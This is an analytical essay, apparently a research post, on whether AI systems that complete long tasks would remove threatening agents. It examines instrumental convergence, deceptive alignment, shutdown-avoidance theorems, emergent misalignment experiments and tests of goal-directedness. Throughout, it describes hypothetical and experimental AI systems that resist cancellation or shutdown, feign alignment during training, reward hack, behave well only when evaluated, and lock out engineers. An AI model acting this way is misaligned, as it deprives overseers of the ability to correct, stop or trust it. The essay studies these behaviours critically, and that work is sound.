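Suppose that 95% of goal-directed systems seek to eliminate threatening agents, but only 10% of those that complete a certain kind of task do. Then at most 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%, of goal-directed systems complete that kind of task. Among 1,000 goal-directed systems, only 50 leave threatening agents alone. Those 50 include nine in ten of the systems that complete the task, so at most 55 systems complete it.

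Even 5.6% is possible only if every other goal-directed system seeks to eliminate threats. If 98% of the others do, the task-completing systems must make up about 3.4% of the total. The table gives the limit for some other pairs of estimates.

| Goal-directed systems that eliminate threats | Task-completing systems that eliminate threats | Largest possible share of task-completing systems |
|---|---|---|
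| 99% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 33% |

The last row matters because, in the reconstructed argument, goal-directed systems only "often" seek to eliminate threatening agents. If "often" means 70% of systems, the other 30% could complete tasks and mostly leave people alone. The weaker the general claim is, the less it can establish about any one system.

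The town's vets are exactly at the limit, since they make up 5% of its prescribers and (1 − 0.95) / (1 − 0) is also 5%. In the commenter's own example, a person reports a tiger in the back yard to a veterinary department, which sends staff prepared for a feline. If 99.9% of the felines they meet are harmless but only 10% of tigers are, tigers can be at most about 0.11% of those felines. Even with tigers that rare, the staff are in danger if they forget that the caller reported one.

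### Whether systems that do long tasks are the exceptions

The commenter accepted that losing information can mislead, but doubted that MIRI had lost any that mattered. Systems that do complex things over a long time are the standard example of systems that pursue instrumental goals, so they can hardly be a tiny, unusual part of that class.

This reply defends the original inference, and the bound shows how it would work. Rearranged, it gives a minimum for the probability we want:

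P(A | X) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(A | Y)) / P(X | Y)

If 95% of goal-directed systems seek to eliminate threats and half of goal-directed systems do long tasks, at least 90% of the systems that do long tasks seek to eliminate threats. If only a fifth do long tasks, the minimum is 75%. If only a twentieth do, the minimum is 0%, so the general claim no longer guarantees that any of them seek to eliminate threats.

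The author answered that arguments for instrumental convergence rely on a vague way of weighting all possible goal-directed agents. Under any such weighting, the behaviour that completes one particular long task will be a tiny part of the whole, so P(X | Y) is easily small enough. The commenter replied that X was supposed to cover anything that does long tasks, a much larger class than stadium builders.

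Each is right about the class it discusses. Stadium builders could easily be under 5.6% of goal-directed systems. But MIRI means long-horizon problem-solving in general, which it considers essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. If the two classes are the same, P(X | Y) is 1, so the dilution objection fails for the general class.

The reply has a drawback, because the bound can also lower P(A | Y). Suppose that 80% of goal-directed systems do long tasks, and that only 10% of those seek to eliminate threatening agents. Even if all the remaining goal-directed systems do, P(A | Y) is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. So anyone who says that long-task systems are typical of goal-directed systems can't also treat the 95% as settled before looking at what long-task systems do, because evidence that those systems are mostly peaceful would count against it.

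The reply also leaves the developer of a particular system with the original problem. Suppose that 95% of all long-task systems seek to eliminate threats. If 1% of long-task systems build public stadiums, all of those could be among the 5% that don't. The 95% figure is a reasonable estimate for somebody who knows only that a system does long tasks, but the developer also knows what the system was trained on and how it behaved on its last ten projects.

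### Which probabilities

Another commenter thought that the dilution essay had misidentified the error in its own example. A number isn't likely to be large just because it is a 32-bit integer. The conclusion about a million children also needs the unstated assumption that every such integer is equally likely, which nobody should believe. The commenter blamed this bad probability distribution and saw nothing wrong with placing a number in a larger set.

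The author replied that a uniform distribution seems reasonable for someone guessing an unknown integer with no other information. The commenter JBlack disagreed, since most 32-bit integers that people use are small. JBlack suggested that the chance of a number being at least x might fall roughly as x^−0.2, with an additional 20–40% chance of zero.

If the chance of zero is 30% and the rest follows that curve, the probability of a million or more is 0.7 × 1,000,000^−0.2, or about 4%, which is still ridiculous for a number of children. The same distribution gives the stranger a 38% chance of having at least twenty. As JBlack noted, the estimate is still bad once one learns that the number counts children, but not nearly as bad as 99.95%.

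So a better distribution can make the error smaller without removing it. The commenter also claimed that if X makes Y likely and Y makes A likely, X must make A likely, provided both links are strong enough. The town's vets are a counterexample. All of them are prescribers, and 95% of prescribers can prescribe Ozempic, yet the vets can't. Raising the figure to 99.9% wouldn't help if vets were the remaining 0.1%. The second link would be strong enough for any share of vets only if it had no exceptions.

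The complaint about unstated distributions does apply to the AI argument, however, and causes more trouble there than in the example about children. The author distinguishes two thought experiments. In one, we list useful things that people would like an advanced AI to do, and arrive at something like the stadium builder. In the other, we imagine agents of a certain type, and arrive at instrumental convergence. A kind of system that is common in the first thought experiment may be very rare in the second.

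Suppose that 10% of the systems that complete ordinary projects seek to eliminate threats, compared with 96% of all other goal-directed systems. If project-completing systems make up 1% of the list of imagined agents, about 95% of the agents on that list seek to eliminate threats. If they make up 90% of the list of systems that customers want, only about 19% of the systems on that list do. The claim that goal-directed systems usually seek to eliminate threats is therefore true of the first list but not the second, only because the lists contain the two kinds of system in different proportions. The bound also requires all its probabilities to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply when P(A | Y) comes from the imagined agents and P(A | X) from the customers' list.

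MIRI relies on a distribution when it argues that ignorance about a superintelligence's goals is no reason for optimism. It compares someone who gives good and bad outcomes equal odds to someone who thinks they have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because they will either win or lose. MIRI holds that most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones. The comparison refutes the claim that ignorance makes the odds even. But we know the odds in a lottery because we know how the organisers draw the numbers. The odds for humanity depend on how training selects among possible goals, and bad goals could outnumber good ones without being more likely to be selected.

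One critic of the dilution essay described how the draw might work. In this account, developers get a more or less random system from among those that looked enough like a stadium builder during training, rather than one they have specified to build stadiums and do nothing else, and many systems behave well in training but not afterwards. This is the most useful distribution offered in the exchange, because it describes systems that somebody might build. But to get a value for P(A | X), we would still need to know how many of the systems that pass as stadium builders would also eliminate a threatening agent when given the chance.

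### Getting people out of the way

Other replies derive threat removal directly from the task of building the stadium. Some residents don't want a stadium, so removing them would be useful to an AI that builds one. The commenter who derived the bound suggested that this might be why no important information had been lost.

If this is right, P(A | X) is high and the original conclusion is true. But this is a new argument for that conclusion, because it starts from the stadium itself and no longer depends on a claim about goal-directed systems in general. It also works only if removing opponents is better for the project than negotiating with them, not just useful, and the commenter had already conceded that eliminating people might be counterproductive for a stadium builder.

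The author objected that any discussion of the builder's incentives is premature. The commenter asked why, since incentives seem a sensible way to model a system that acts as though it had a purpose, moving the world towards having more stadiums. The author again answered that completing a task doesn't show what, if anything, the system wants.

A complete ban on talking about incentives seems too strict. If a builder has replaced six suppliers who let it down, it is reasonable to expect it to replace the seventh. Its record supports this limited prediction about a familiar kind of obstacle, but not the prediction that it would ruin a residents' association, because so far it has only negotiated with residents. If anything, its history of negotiating when opposed gives us some reason to expect it to negotiate again. An incentive to do something worse matters only if the builder recognises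 the option and lets the incentive guide it, and the defenders still have to show this.

### Harder tasks and longer ones

Several commenters thought the stadium was a badly chosen example. One said that people already know how to build stadiums and can easily check the result, so the task is unlike anything the world would need a superintelligence for. Developers can break the work into smaller jobs for AI systems that behave predictably. For something like eliminating all diseases or liberating the people of North Korea, they wouldn't know the steps in advance. The system might have to create other AI systems as it went along, until nobody understood the whole system.

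The critic added that even the stadium builder needs some ability to deal with threats, since it will meet squatters, dishonest contractors and corrupt regulators. People understand stadiums, so they might be able to specify which threats it should deal with and how. This would be much harder for a task beyond human ability.

The author replied that eliminating disease differs from building a stadium in degree but not in kind. It would take exceptionally good science, along with negotiation, project management and office politics, but it would not require eliminating threatening agents. Overthrowing North Korea's government is different, and the author had already said that AI systems working under attack are more worrying. An AI assigned to overthrow a government would have to remove threats as part of the task, so predicting that it would do so requires no theory about its hidden goals.

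The critic is right that one easy example can't show that all useful tasks are safe. An AI that eliminates disease could be very dangerous even if one that builds a stadium is peaceful. But the critic's reply replaces X with a different task and adds a claim about that task, such as that nobody can specify acceptable methods for it. These additions are sensible and make a better argument than the one in the reconstruction, but they don't justify the step from "it shows goal-directed behaviour" to "it eliminates threatening agents".

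The commenter who derived the bound thought the problem was time. A stadium is finished after a few years, but an AI might instead want to run one cleanly and maximise its income. It would then benefit from taking over the world economy and directing as much of it as possible into ticket sales. It could make match tickets the standard currency, force people to buy them, or replace the public with robots obsessed with attending. Other examples in the comments were making money, exploring the universe and building as many stadiums as possible. On this view, any task is dangerous if it has no end condition and isn't about keeping humans alive and well.

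The author correctly answered that these are goals, while the question was about tasks. The replies also fail to distinguish a long task from an endless goal. Building a cathedral might take a century, but the task ends when the last stone is in place. An AI could run a stadium for fifty years by meeting a fixed budget each season, without ever trying to earn as much as physically possible. If a system does want to maximise income without limit, there is a much stronger case for expecting it to seize resources, but we can't infer that it wants this from the fact that it has run a stadium for fifty years.

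One reader tried to combine the two sides. This reader thought the argument had a gap as a deduction, which MIRI should fill, but probably had a sound version as a search for the best explanation, perhaps one in which competition eliminates systems that can't defend themselves. Another reader pointed out that nearly every argument about AI going wrong leaves some assumption unstated, such as that programmers don't make a major last-minute breakthrough. This is true, but everyone in the debate would grant that assumption for the sake of argument, while the assumption that behaviour on tasks extends to threats is in dispute. A promising idea about how to support the disputed assumption isn't enough to estimate P(A | X).

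### Whether the reconstruction is fair to MIRI

The author calls the four-step version a caricature, and told a commenter that MIRI's argument was too scattered to quote without seeming selective. The four-step version leaves out several things that MIRI says.

The most obvious is MIRI's case that training instils the wrong goals. One commenter imagined that a builder whose training had accidentally taught it to ignore the law might threaten the mayor to get a permit or hire gangs to harass people living on the site. The author replied that the question of wrong goals comes logically after the step that the dilution essay disputes. MIRI's discussion of wrong goals is about which goal a trained system will pursue. MIRI predicts that it will be a stand-in for the intended goal, and that we can't foresee which one, much as humans came to crave sweet and fatty food, which once reliably indicated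 good nutrition. If a stadium builder has no goal that governs its behaviour in new situations, the question of which goal it has doesn't arise.

The author is right about the order of the steps, but the omission still isn't harmless. MIRI predicts that superintelligences would eliminate rivals if they had the wrong goals and an easy way to do it. In MIRI's example, an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill treats people in its way as obstacles, just like a wall. MIRI considers this perhaps only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than people, but an enormous problem once it is smarter. The third step of the reconstruction omits these conditions and makes a claim about all systems that pursue goals.

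The charge of dilution therefore also applies to the critic. If we know that a system is far more intelligent than people, has a goal they didn't intend and could easily eliminate them, we shouldn't ignore this and estimate what an ordinary stadium builder would do. In a footnote, the author says it would be better to understand somewhat superhuman systems before wildly superhuman ones. That is a reasonable order of study, but an estimate for the weaker system can't simply replace one for the stronger. We want the probability of A given everything we know, including the task, the system's abilities and whatever we have learned about its goals.

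The reconstruction is closer to MIRI's earlier section on goal-oriented behaviour, which does argue from long tasks to goals and from goals to threats. But the reconstruction omits a more direct connection that MIRI makes there between long tasks and threats. According to MIRI, an AI is useful for long tasks because it keeps pursuing its objectives despite every obstacle, and the same persistence would lead it to stop people from interfering.

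This argument takes the task into account. MIRI claims that the same mechanism that gets the stadium built also makes the system resist people, which is a reason to think that P(A | X) itself is high. If true, this would answer much of the objection, although the system could also prevent interference by locking a gate instead of killing the person outside it. MIRI supports the claim mainly with the analogy between a person and a wall. A builder that is good at getting round walls may have learned to get past whatever blocks it, people included. But it may instead have learned many separate skills, such as how to negotiate with a planning committee and how to stop work when the client calls.

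## Whether goal-directedness spreads from tasks to threats

If we know only that the stadium builder builds stadiums, we need an extra premise to conclude that it would remove threats. One possible premise is that the task itself includes threats the system must counter to finish. Another is goal generalisation, the hypothesis that a system trained to pursue goals on some tasks acquires the wider traits of goal-directed agents.

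### Tasks with enemies

Suppose the builder has to work under attack. Hackers try to corrupt its steel orders, a rival contractor files lawsuits to delay it, and if the site is in a war zone, drones hit the cranes. A builder that finishes anyway must have dealt with its attackers somehow, so in this case the ability to do the task implies some ability to handle threats. The scenario is plausible because many people talk about advanced AI as a means to geopolitical dominance, and a system used for that would have enemies.

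The builder can do much of this defence without removing any threat, by keeping backups, answering the lawsuits and putting a roof over the cranes. Some defensive measures, such as disabling the hackers' servers, might count as threat removal. It is harder to say whether a system that has learned to resist attackers would also resist people who are entitled to stop it.

Computer security is a case where goal-directedness wouldn't spread from tasks to threats. Suppose an AI system building software for a client locks out a hacker who is using a stolen password. The next day, the client's engineer logs in with a valid key and orders a halt. Being good at blocking intruders doesn't require the system to resist the engineer. The skill consists largely of telling the two apart, so a system that locked out the engineer would be bad at security.

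A military example suggests the opposite. An army trains a drone to keep flying when the enemy sends forged recall orders, and all 1,000 recall orders in the exercises are forgeries. A drone that checks each order and rejects the forgeries responds correctly every time, but so does a drone that ignores all recall orders. Only the first drone returns when the commander sends a genuine order. If 50 of the 1,000 orders had been genuine, the second drone would have made 50 mistakes, and training could have corrected it.

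Legal attacks are a harder case because the court hearing the rival's lawsuit also has legitimate authority over the builder. A builder rewarded for keeping work going through lawsuits may learn to treat an injunction as just another obstacle.

An adversarial task therefore gives us a reason to expect some action against attackers. Its implications for overseers depend on whether training included genuine orders to stop. Replacing "works under cyber attack" with "works under adversarial pressure", and then reasoning about all systems under pressure, again weakens the premise by broadening it.

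### How a disposition could outgrow its tasks

Goal generalisation doesn't need any enemies. It could happen like this:

1. Developers reward a system for succeeding at many different tasks.
2. Several internal mechanisms would earn the same reward. The system could have a separate habit for each kind of task, or one general procedure that works out what outcome the task calls for and searches for a way to bring it about.
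3. Training tends to find mechanisms that a network can represent simply. With enough tasks, the general procedure is simpler than the collection of habits.
4. In a situation that training never covered, none of the habits may apply, but the general procedure still runs. It searches for a way past whatever is blocking the outcome, which might be an engineer with an off switch.

Suppose that each habit takes 20 units of description, while the general procedure takes 600 units plus 5 for each kind of task. For 10 kinds of task, the habits are simpler, at 200 units against 650. The two are equal at 40 kinds, and at 200 kinds the general procedure is simpler, at 1,600 units against 4,000. But a rule to stop when the client cancels might add only 10 units to the 1,600. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to expect a general procedure than to expect one that overrides the client. The rule is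 worth the extra 10 units if training includes cancellations, but otherwise nothing in training favours including it.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a real example of a broad disposition. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chat model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. A network may represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English", because the first has fewer restrictions. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to extend in a similar way to longer periods and more ambitious actions. The example supports this mechanism, but the disposition that spread to French was obedience, which would make the stadium builder easier to stop.

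Ngo and colleagues also describe how the wrong goal could carry over to new situations. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. After training with more boxes than keys, the agent was tested with more keys than boxes, and it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Many real tasks require money or materials, so training on them could similarly instil a goal of acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks have internal goals, and claim only that such goals will become more common.

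### Stretching a goal over time

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes a more specific argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because that helps it keep a different goal until it can safely act on it. In training it behaves exactly like a model that sincerely shares its developers' goals, so which model the developers get depends on the biases of the training process. Hubinger illustrates such a bias with an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. The classifier could sort the training images perfectly by either colour or shape, but swapping the colours shows that it learned colour.

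Nobody understands these biases well, so Hubinger considers two accounts of them. In the first, the result depends on the route that training takes. Early on, the model learns proxies, or rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, the proxy might be to go right. The model also learns about the world, and eventually about how its own training works. Training could perfect the proxies, or make the model aim at whatever its developers want, but either would take many small corrections. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal would take far fewer. If a model has the long-term goal of getting coins, and can predict that training will alter it if it misbehaves, doing exactly what its developers want for now serves that goal. Its performance improves at once, and training then puts little pressure on the goal to change.

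On the other account, training reliably finds the simplest model that fits the data. A model that shares its developers' goal must encode all of that goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out what the developers want as it goes along. This extra reasoning makes it slower, so a bias towards fast computation would make training less likely to produce it. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on such a bias, since the smallest models that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data. He concludes that deception is the likely default on both accounts.

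His argument assumes that training is demanding enough for the model to understand fully what its developers want. The second account also treats the model as a store of knowledge, a search procedure and an objective, although Hubinger expects real models to be messier. When applied to the stadium builder, this picture assumes most of what is in dispute, because a model with an objective and a general search procedure is already close to a goal-directed agent. The argument is then about which goal it has and how long the goal lasts. The route-dependent account also requires a proxy that works as a goal. If "go right" is only a reflex, making it last longer produces an agent that keeps walking into the wall and has no plan to deceive anyone.

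Wheaton accepts the concept of deceptive alignment but, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts its probability below 1% for transformative AI. He allows that AI agents could become manipulative in other ways, such as by pursuing reward directly. Even in Hubinger's account, the model first responds to the threat from its developers by complying. It would try to remove them only later, if it found an opportunity and had no better option.

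### Goals that fit the training equally well

The theorem of Turner and colleagues counts every way of shuffling a set of rewards, including ways that training would rule out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training leaves open. A goal is training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was the best way to pursue it. In the coin game, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

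Now suppose that the trained agent is in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training never visited these states, so their rewards can take any values without changing what was best in training. The proof then works by swapping rewards:

1. Take any compatible goal that favours shutting down.
2. Choose a state that the agent can keep returning to if it carries on, such as working on a new site. Swap the reward for this state with the reward for being shut down.
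3. The resulting goal fits the training just as well, but now favours carrying on.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

With nine new sites, that is 90%. The swap works because the agent can collect a site's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once, so the agent must be patient enough to value the repeated visits more than a single one. Suppose the builder reaches a site on the fifth step and stays there. If it values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, its time there is worth about 6.6 times as much as a single visit on the first step. At 50%, it is worth only an eighth as much, so the proof no longer covers that site.

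Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training selects this goal at random from those compatible with the agent's training. They also assume that the agent is patient, no reward is negative, and there are finitely many states and actions. Finally, the new situation must be so different that the agent can never return to any state it visited in training. A stadium builder that refused a cancellation and went back to designing roofs, as it had in training, would break this last assumption. If training had included cancellations and the builder had stopped each time, any goal that favoured carrying on in those cases would no longer be compatible.

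The random selection also conflicts with Hubinger's second account, in which training favours simple goals. A rule such as "stop when the client says so" covers both familiar and unfamiliar cancellations, so on that account training might favour it over a goal that treats them differently. The theorem does show that, if a system has learned a goal, its good behaviour in training can be consistent with many goals that would make it avoid shutdown elsewhere. It doesn't show that training on tasks produces a goal. Like Turner and colleagues' theorem, it is about staying on, not removing threats.

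### Building the stadium without a general goal

A developer could assemble the stadium builder from separate narrow systems for checking structural loads, comparing steel prices, scheduling cranes and drafting replies to residents. Even if the stadium is unlike any other, each system does work close to what its developers tested it on. Eric Drexler has similarly proposed organising advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks. If people know how each system behaves, they can explain how the stadium gets built without supposing that any system acquired a general drive to overcome opposition.

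Alternatively, developers could train a single system in an accurate simulation and watch what it does when simulated residents object. Some of what it learned might be dangerous on a real site, though many of the lessons that didn't transfer would probably just make it a worse builder. A simulation accurate enough for the system to learn to build real stadiums would probably also show fairly accurately how it would treat real residents.

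Both methods are hypothetical, and economic pressure may push developers towards more general agents. But the methods show that the ability to build a stadium needn't come from goal generalisation.

A system made of narrow parts can still behave in ways that none of the parts does alone. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, points out that people impose different and sometimes conflicting ends at different levels of a complex AI system. Suppose the builder includes a monitor that restarts any component that stops. The client cancels the project by stopping the crane scheduler and the steel buyer, and the monitor starts them again. The builder keeps pouring concrete although no component has the goal of finishing the stadium. Testing the components separately might not reveal this. But this narrow fault gives no reason to expect the builder to act against the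 client's lawyer.

The earlier objection that training selects only for looking right in training still applies to simulation. Suppose that 100 candidate builders complete every simulated project, and 30 of them would resist a real cancellation. More simulated projects without a cancellation would not remove any of the 30. Adding simulated cancellations might expose 20 of them. The other ten resist only when they can tell that the project is real, so they would be among the 80 that pass.

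Behaviour of this kind doesn't require a sophisticated plan. Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation was over. Hubinger adds that if developers catch a deceptive model by giving it a fake opportunity to misbehave, retraining may only make it more cautious.

These replies refute the claim that a good record in simulation guarantees good behaviour outside it, but they don't explain why 30 of the 100 builders would resist a cancellation. That number has to come from a theory of what training produces, or from experiments.

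### Experiments on bad behaviour that spreads

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), who named the effect emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

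Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another model to score the answers for harm and filter out incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the retrained model did 20% of the time. The retrained model's answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for a retrained version of the newer GPT-4.1.

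The control experiments matter most for goal generalisation. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to express as well as on their content.

Other training data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The data often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the trained model gave some misaligned answers. They also cite work by Mia Taylor and colleagues on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Models that learned to reward hack on harmless tasks became misaligned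 elsewhere too. This is closer to the stadium builder's situation, since developers who reward the builder for passing inspections might teach it to fool the inspectors.

The effect also appears in other model families. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. The rate fell to between 21% and 24% when researchers extracted a pattern associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the trained model's internal activity.

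Some findings suggest that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but did not find a clearly better-aligned model that fitted the narrow training data as well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who added a training penalty to look for solutions that stayed narrow. These results fit the third step of the mechanism above, in which training settles on a broad disposition because it is easier to find than a narrow one.

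However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the effect depends heavily on superficial features of the data. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. Betley and colleagues also found that misaligned answers were more common when a question's format resembled the training data.

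### A goal or a character

If the insecure-code models had acquired a general goal, their answers to different questions should serve a common outcome. Recommending a hitman to one user and praising Nazi ideology to another does not obviously do so. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from cases in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

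A change of character explains the results better. A model learns from human writing what a malicious adviser would say, and such an adviser would write answers that conceal a security flaw. This would explain why the same code has no such effect when a user asks for insecure code. Other researchers have found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which is then active on questions unrelated to programming. The sensitivity to length and format suggests that surface patterns also affect the measured rates, so the new character is far from stable.

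Models learned this character from examples of bad conduct, and those that learned to write secure code did not acquire it. The experiments therefore don't show that getting better at a task makes a system hostile to people who might interrupt it. They also mostly trained models to imitate a few thousand short answers, whereas the argument about stadium builders concerns systems rewarded for finishing long projects. One view in *a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* is that current fine-tuning mostly selects behaviour that a pretrained model can already produce, much as a prompt would, but that more training on long tasks will produce more coherent agents.

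Current reasoning models may offer better evidence of goals that spread. One participant in the debate about MIRI's essay thought that OpenAI's o-series models infer what kind of training task a prompt resembles and then pursue that task, even when no automatic check exists for it. This would be a general disposition to pursue whatever task a user sets, but it need not include a goal of continuing after the user withdraws the task. Models have also cheated on tests of code that they had trouble writing. But a model whose main goal was to pass tests could also, for example, try to persuade users to set easier ones, so cheating alone doesn't establish so broad a goal.

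A model with a bad character could still remove threats without having any lasting goal. If it has slipped into playing a villain, it might lock out an engineer because a villain would, even if it gained nothing by continuing to run. For the developers of an AI that builds stadiums, the conduct they reward therefore matters as much as the length of the project, because an AI that learns to hide cracks from inspectors could become dangerous even on a job that takes an afternoon.

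## Whether removing a threat shows that a system has goals

A model might lock out an engineer because it is protecting its project, or because it has slipped into playing a villain. The logs would show the same disabled account in either case. People often infer a goal from an event like this, and the way they describe the event makes the inference look easier than it is. In Statement A, a system *seeks* to eliminate threatening agents, which already implies that it has a goal of some kind, whereas the logs are evidence only that the system removed a threat.

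*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems using unethical or unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal. This is nearly true by definition, since a system without a goal can't use means to pursue one. But it doesn't help an observer determine whether the system disabled the account to achieve a goal.

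### Threat removal without a goal-directed agent

The simplest antivirus software compares files with a list of known malicious code and locks away any file that matches. If one of those files was about to delete the antivirus software, the software has removed a threat to itself. But it would do the same to a harmless file containing the same code, and it does nothing about an administrator who decides to uninstall it.

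Killer T cells, part of the immune system, destroy cells that show fragments of a virus on their surface. This often protects the body, including the T cells themselves. In type 1 diabetes, however, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin, which the body needs. T cells respond to a pattern on a cell's surface, whether or not the response helps the body.

Suppose that an administrator instructs a program to close every account unused for thirty days. One of them belongs to the engineer who can switch off the stadium builder. The program has removed a threat to the builder, although nothing in the program's code concerns engineers, switches or stadiums.

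A language model might be continuing a story in which an AI learns that its creator will shut it down at midnight. In a likely next paragraph, the AI seals the laboratory door, because similar things happen in many stories. If the model's output controls a real door, that door locks. The character has the goal of avoiding shutdown, but the model need not have any goal that persists after the story ends.

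Some of these removals serve somebody's goal. The company that sells the antivirus software wants to stop malicious code, and the administrator wants a tidy system. So a removal can be good evidence that someone has a goal without showing that the goal belongs to the system that acted.

### How much the observation should change one's mind

Removing a threat does not prove that a system has goals, but it can still be evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems with goals would remove the threat compared with systems without goals.

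Suppose a laboratory has 100 systems, of which 20 are goal-directed agents. Each receives a message that an engineer will halt its project. Half of the agents disable the engineer's account, which makes 10. So do 30% of the other 80 systems, which makes 24, because of faulty scripts, ambiguous instructions or a message that reads like a thriller. Of the 34 systems that disabled the account, 10 are agents. In symbols, if G means that a system is a goal-directed agent and R means that it removes the threat:

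P(G | R) = P(R | G) × P(G) / [P(R | G) × P(G) + P(R | not G) × P(not G)]

= 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.29

Seeing a system disable the account raises the probability that it is a goal-directed agent from 0.2 to only 0.29. Now suppose that a better test lowers the share of non-agents that disable the account from 0.3 to 0.05, or 4 of 80. Then 10 of the 14 systems that disable it are agents, and the probability is about 0.71. The agents behave as they did before, so the better test is more informative only because fewer non-agents disable the account.

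The result also depends on how likely one thought it was beforehand that the system was an agent.

| Probability before the test | After removal in the weak test | After removal in the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Two people can therefore both end up at 0.71 even though one has learned very little. Someone who started at 0.6 and saw the weak test has moved by only 0.11, and most of their confidence comes from whatever put them at 0.6.

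Repeating the weak test may not help. If the 24 other systems would disable the account every time, the probability is still 0.29 after ten repetitions. Leaving the account alone in the weak test is also little evidence that a system is not an agent. Such a system still has a 15% chance of being one, because half of the agents chose some other response.

### What makes a test better

After seeing the stadium builder disable an engineer's account, researchers can change the situation in ways that would alter the behaviour of a builder protecting its project but not that of most other systems, or the reverse.

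Researchers can change the goal so that halting the site would help the builder do its job. They can make the threat irrelevant, for example by having the engineer halt a different site. They can offer an easier, harmless alternative, such as a form that postpones the halt until the roof is on. They can also vary the wording while keeping the incentives the same.

| Change to the test | A builder protecting its project | A script told to disable the account | A model continuing a thriller |
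|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the site now serves the task | Leaves the account alone | Disables it | Probably disables it |
| The engineer will halt a different site | Leaves the account alone | Disables it | May disable it |
| A form would postpone the halt | Fills in the form | Disables it | Probably disables it |
| A dry memo replaces the dramatic message | Disables the account | Disables it | Probably leaves it alone |

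If these changes exposed 20 of the 24 other systems and none of the 10 agents, 10 of the 14 remaining systems would be agents, which gives the better test's 0.71. The changes test whether the builder removed the engineer in order to finish its project. A system whose final goal was to get rid of engineers would fail these tests because it would disable the account in every row, so failing them doesn't show that a system has no goals.

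Varying the wording only helps if researchers report every result. Suppose a system that isn't an agent has an independent 5% chance of disabling the account under each wording. Over 20 wordings, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once. If researchers publish only the most alarming transcript, the probability that the system is an agent falls from 0.71 to about 0.28, even if an agent would be certain to disable the account at least once.

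*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that used a locked door instead of a threat. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square. When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. So most, but not all, of the key-fetching depended on the need for a key.

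Even in runs where the model never picked up the useless key, 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in about 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who had seen only the grid with the door couldn't have known this. A model could similarly have learned from fiction that AI systems sabotage their monitors, and might sabotage one in a test where it posed no threat.

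### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes the physical stance, in which we predict what a system will do from its construction and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, in which we treat it as if it were a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. On his view, the intentional stance is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour, and no one has to find a desire inside the machine to use it.

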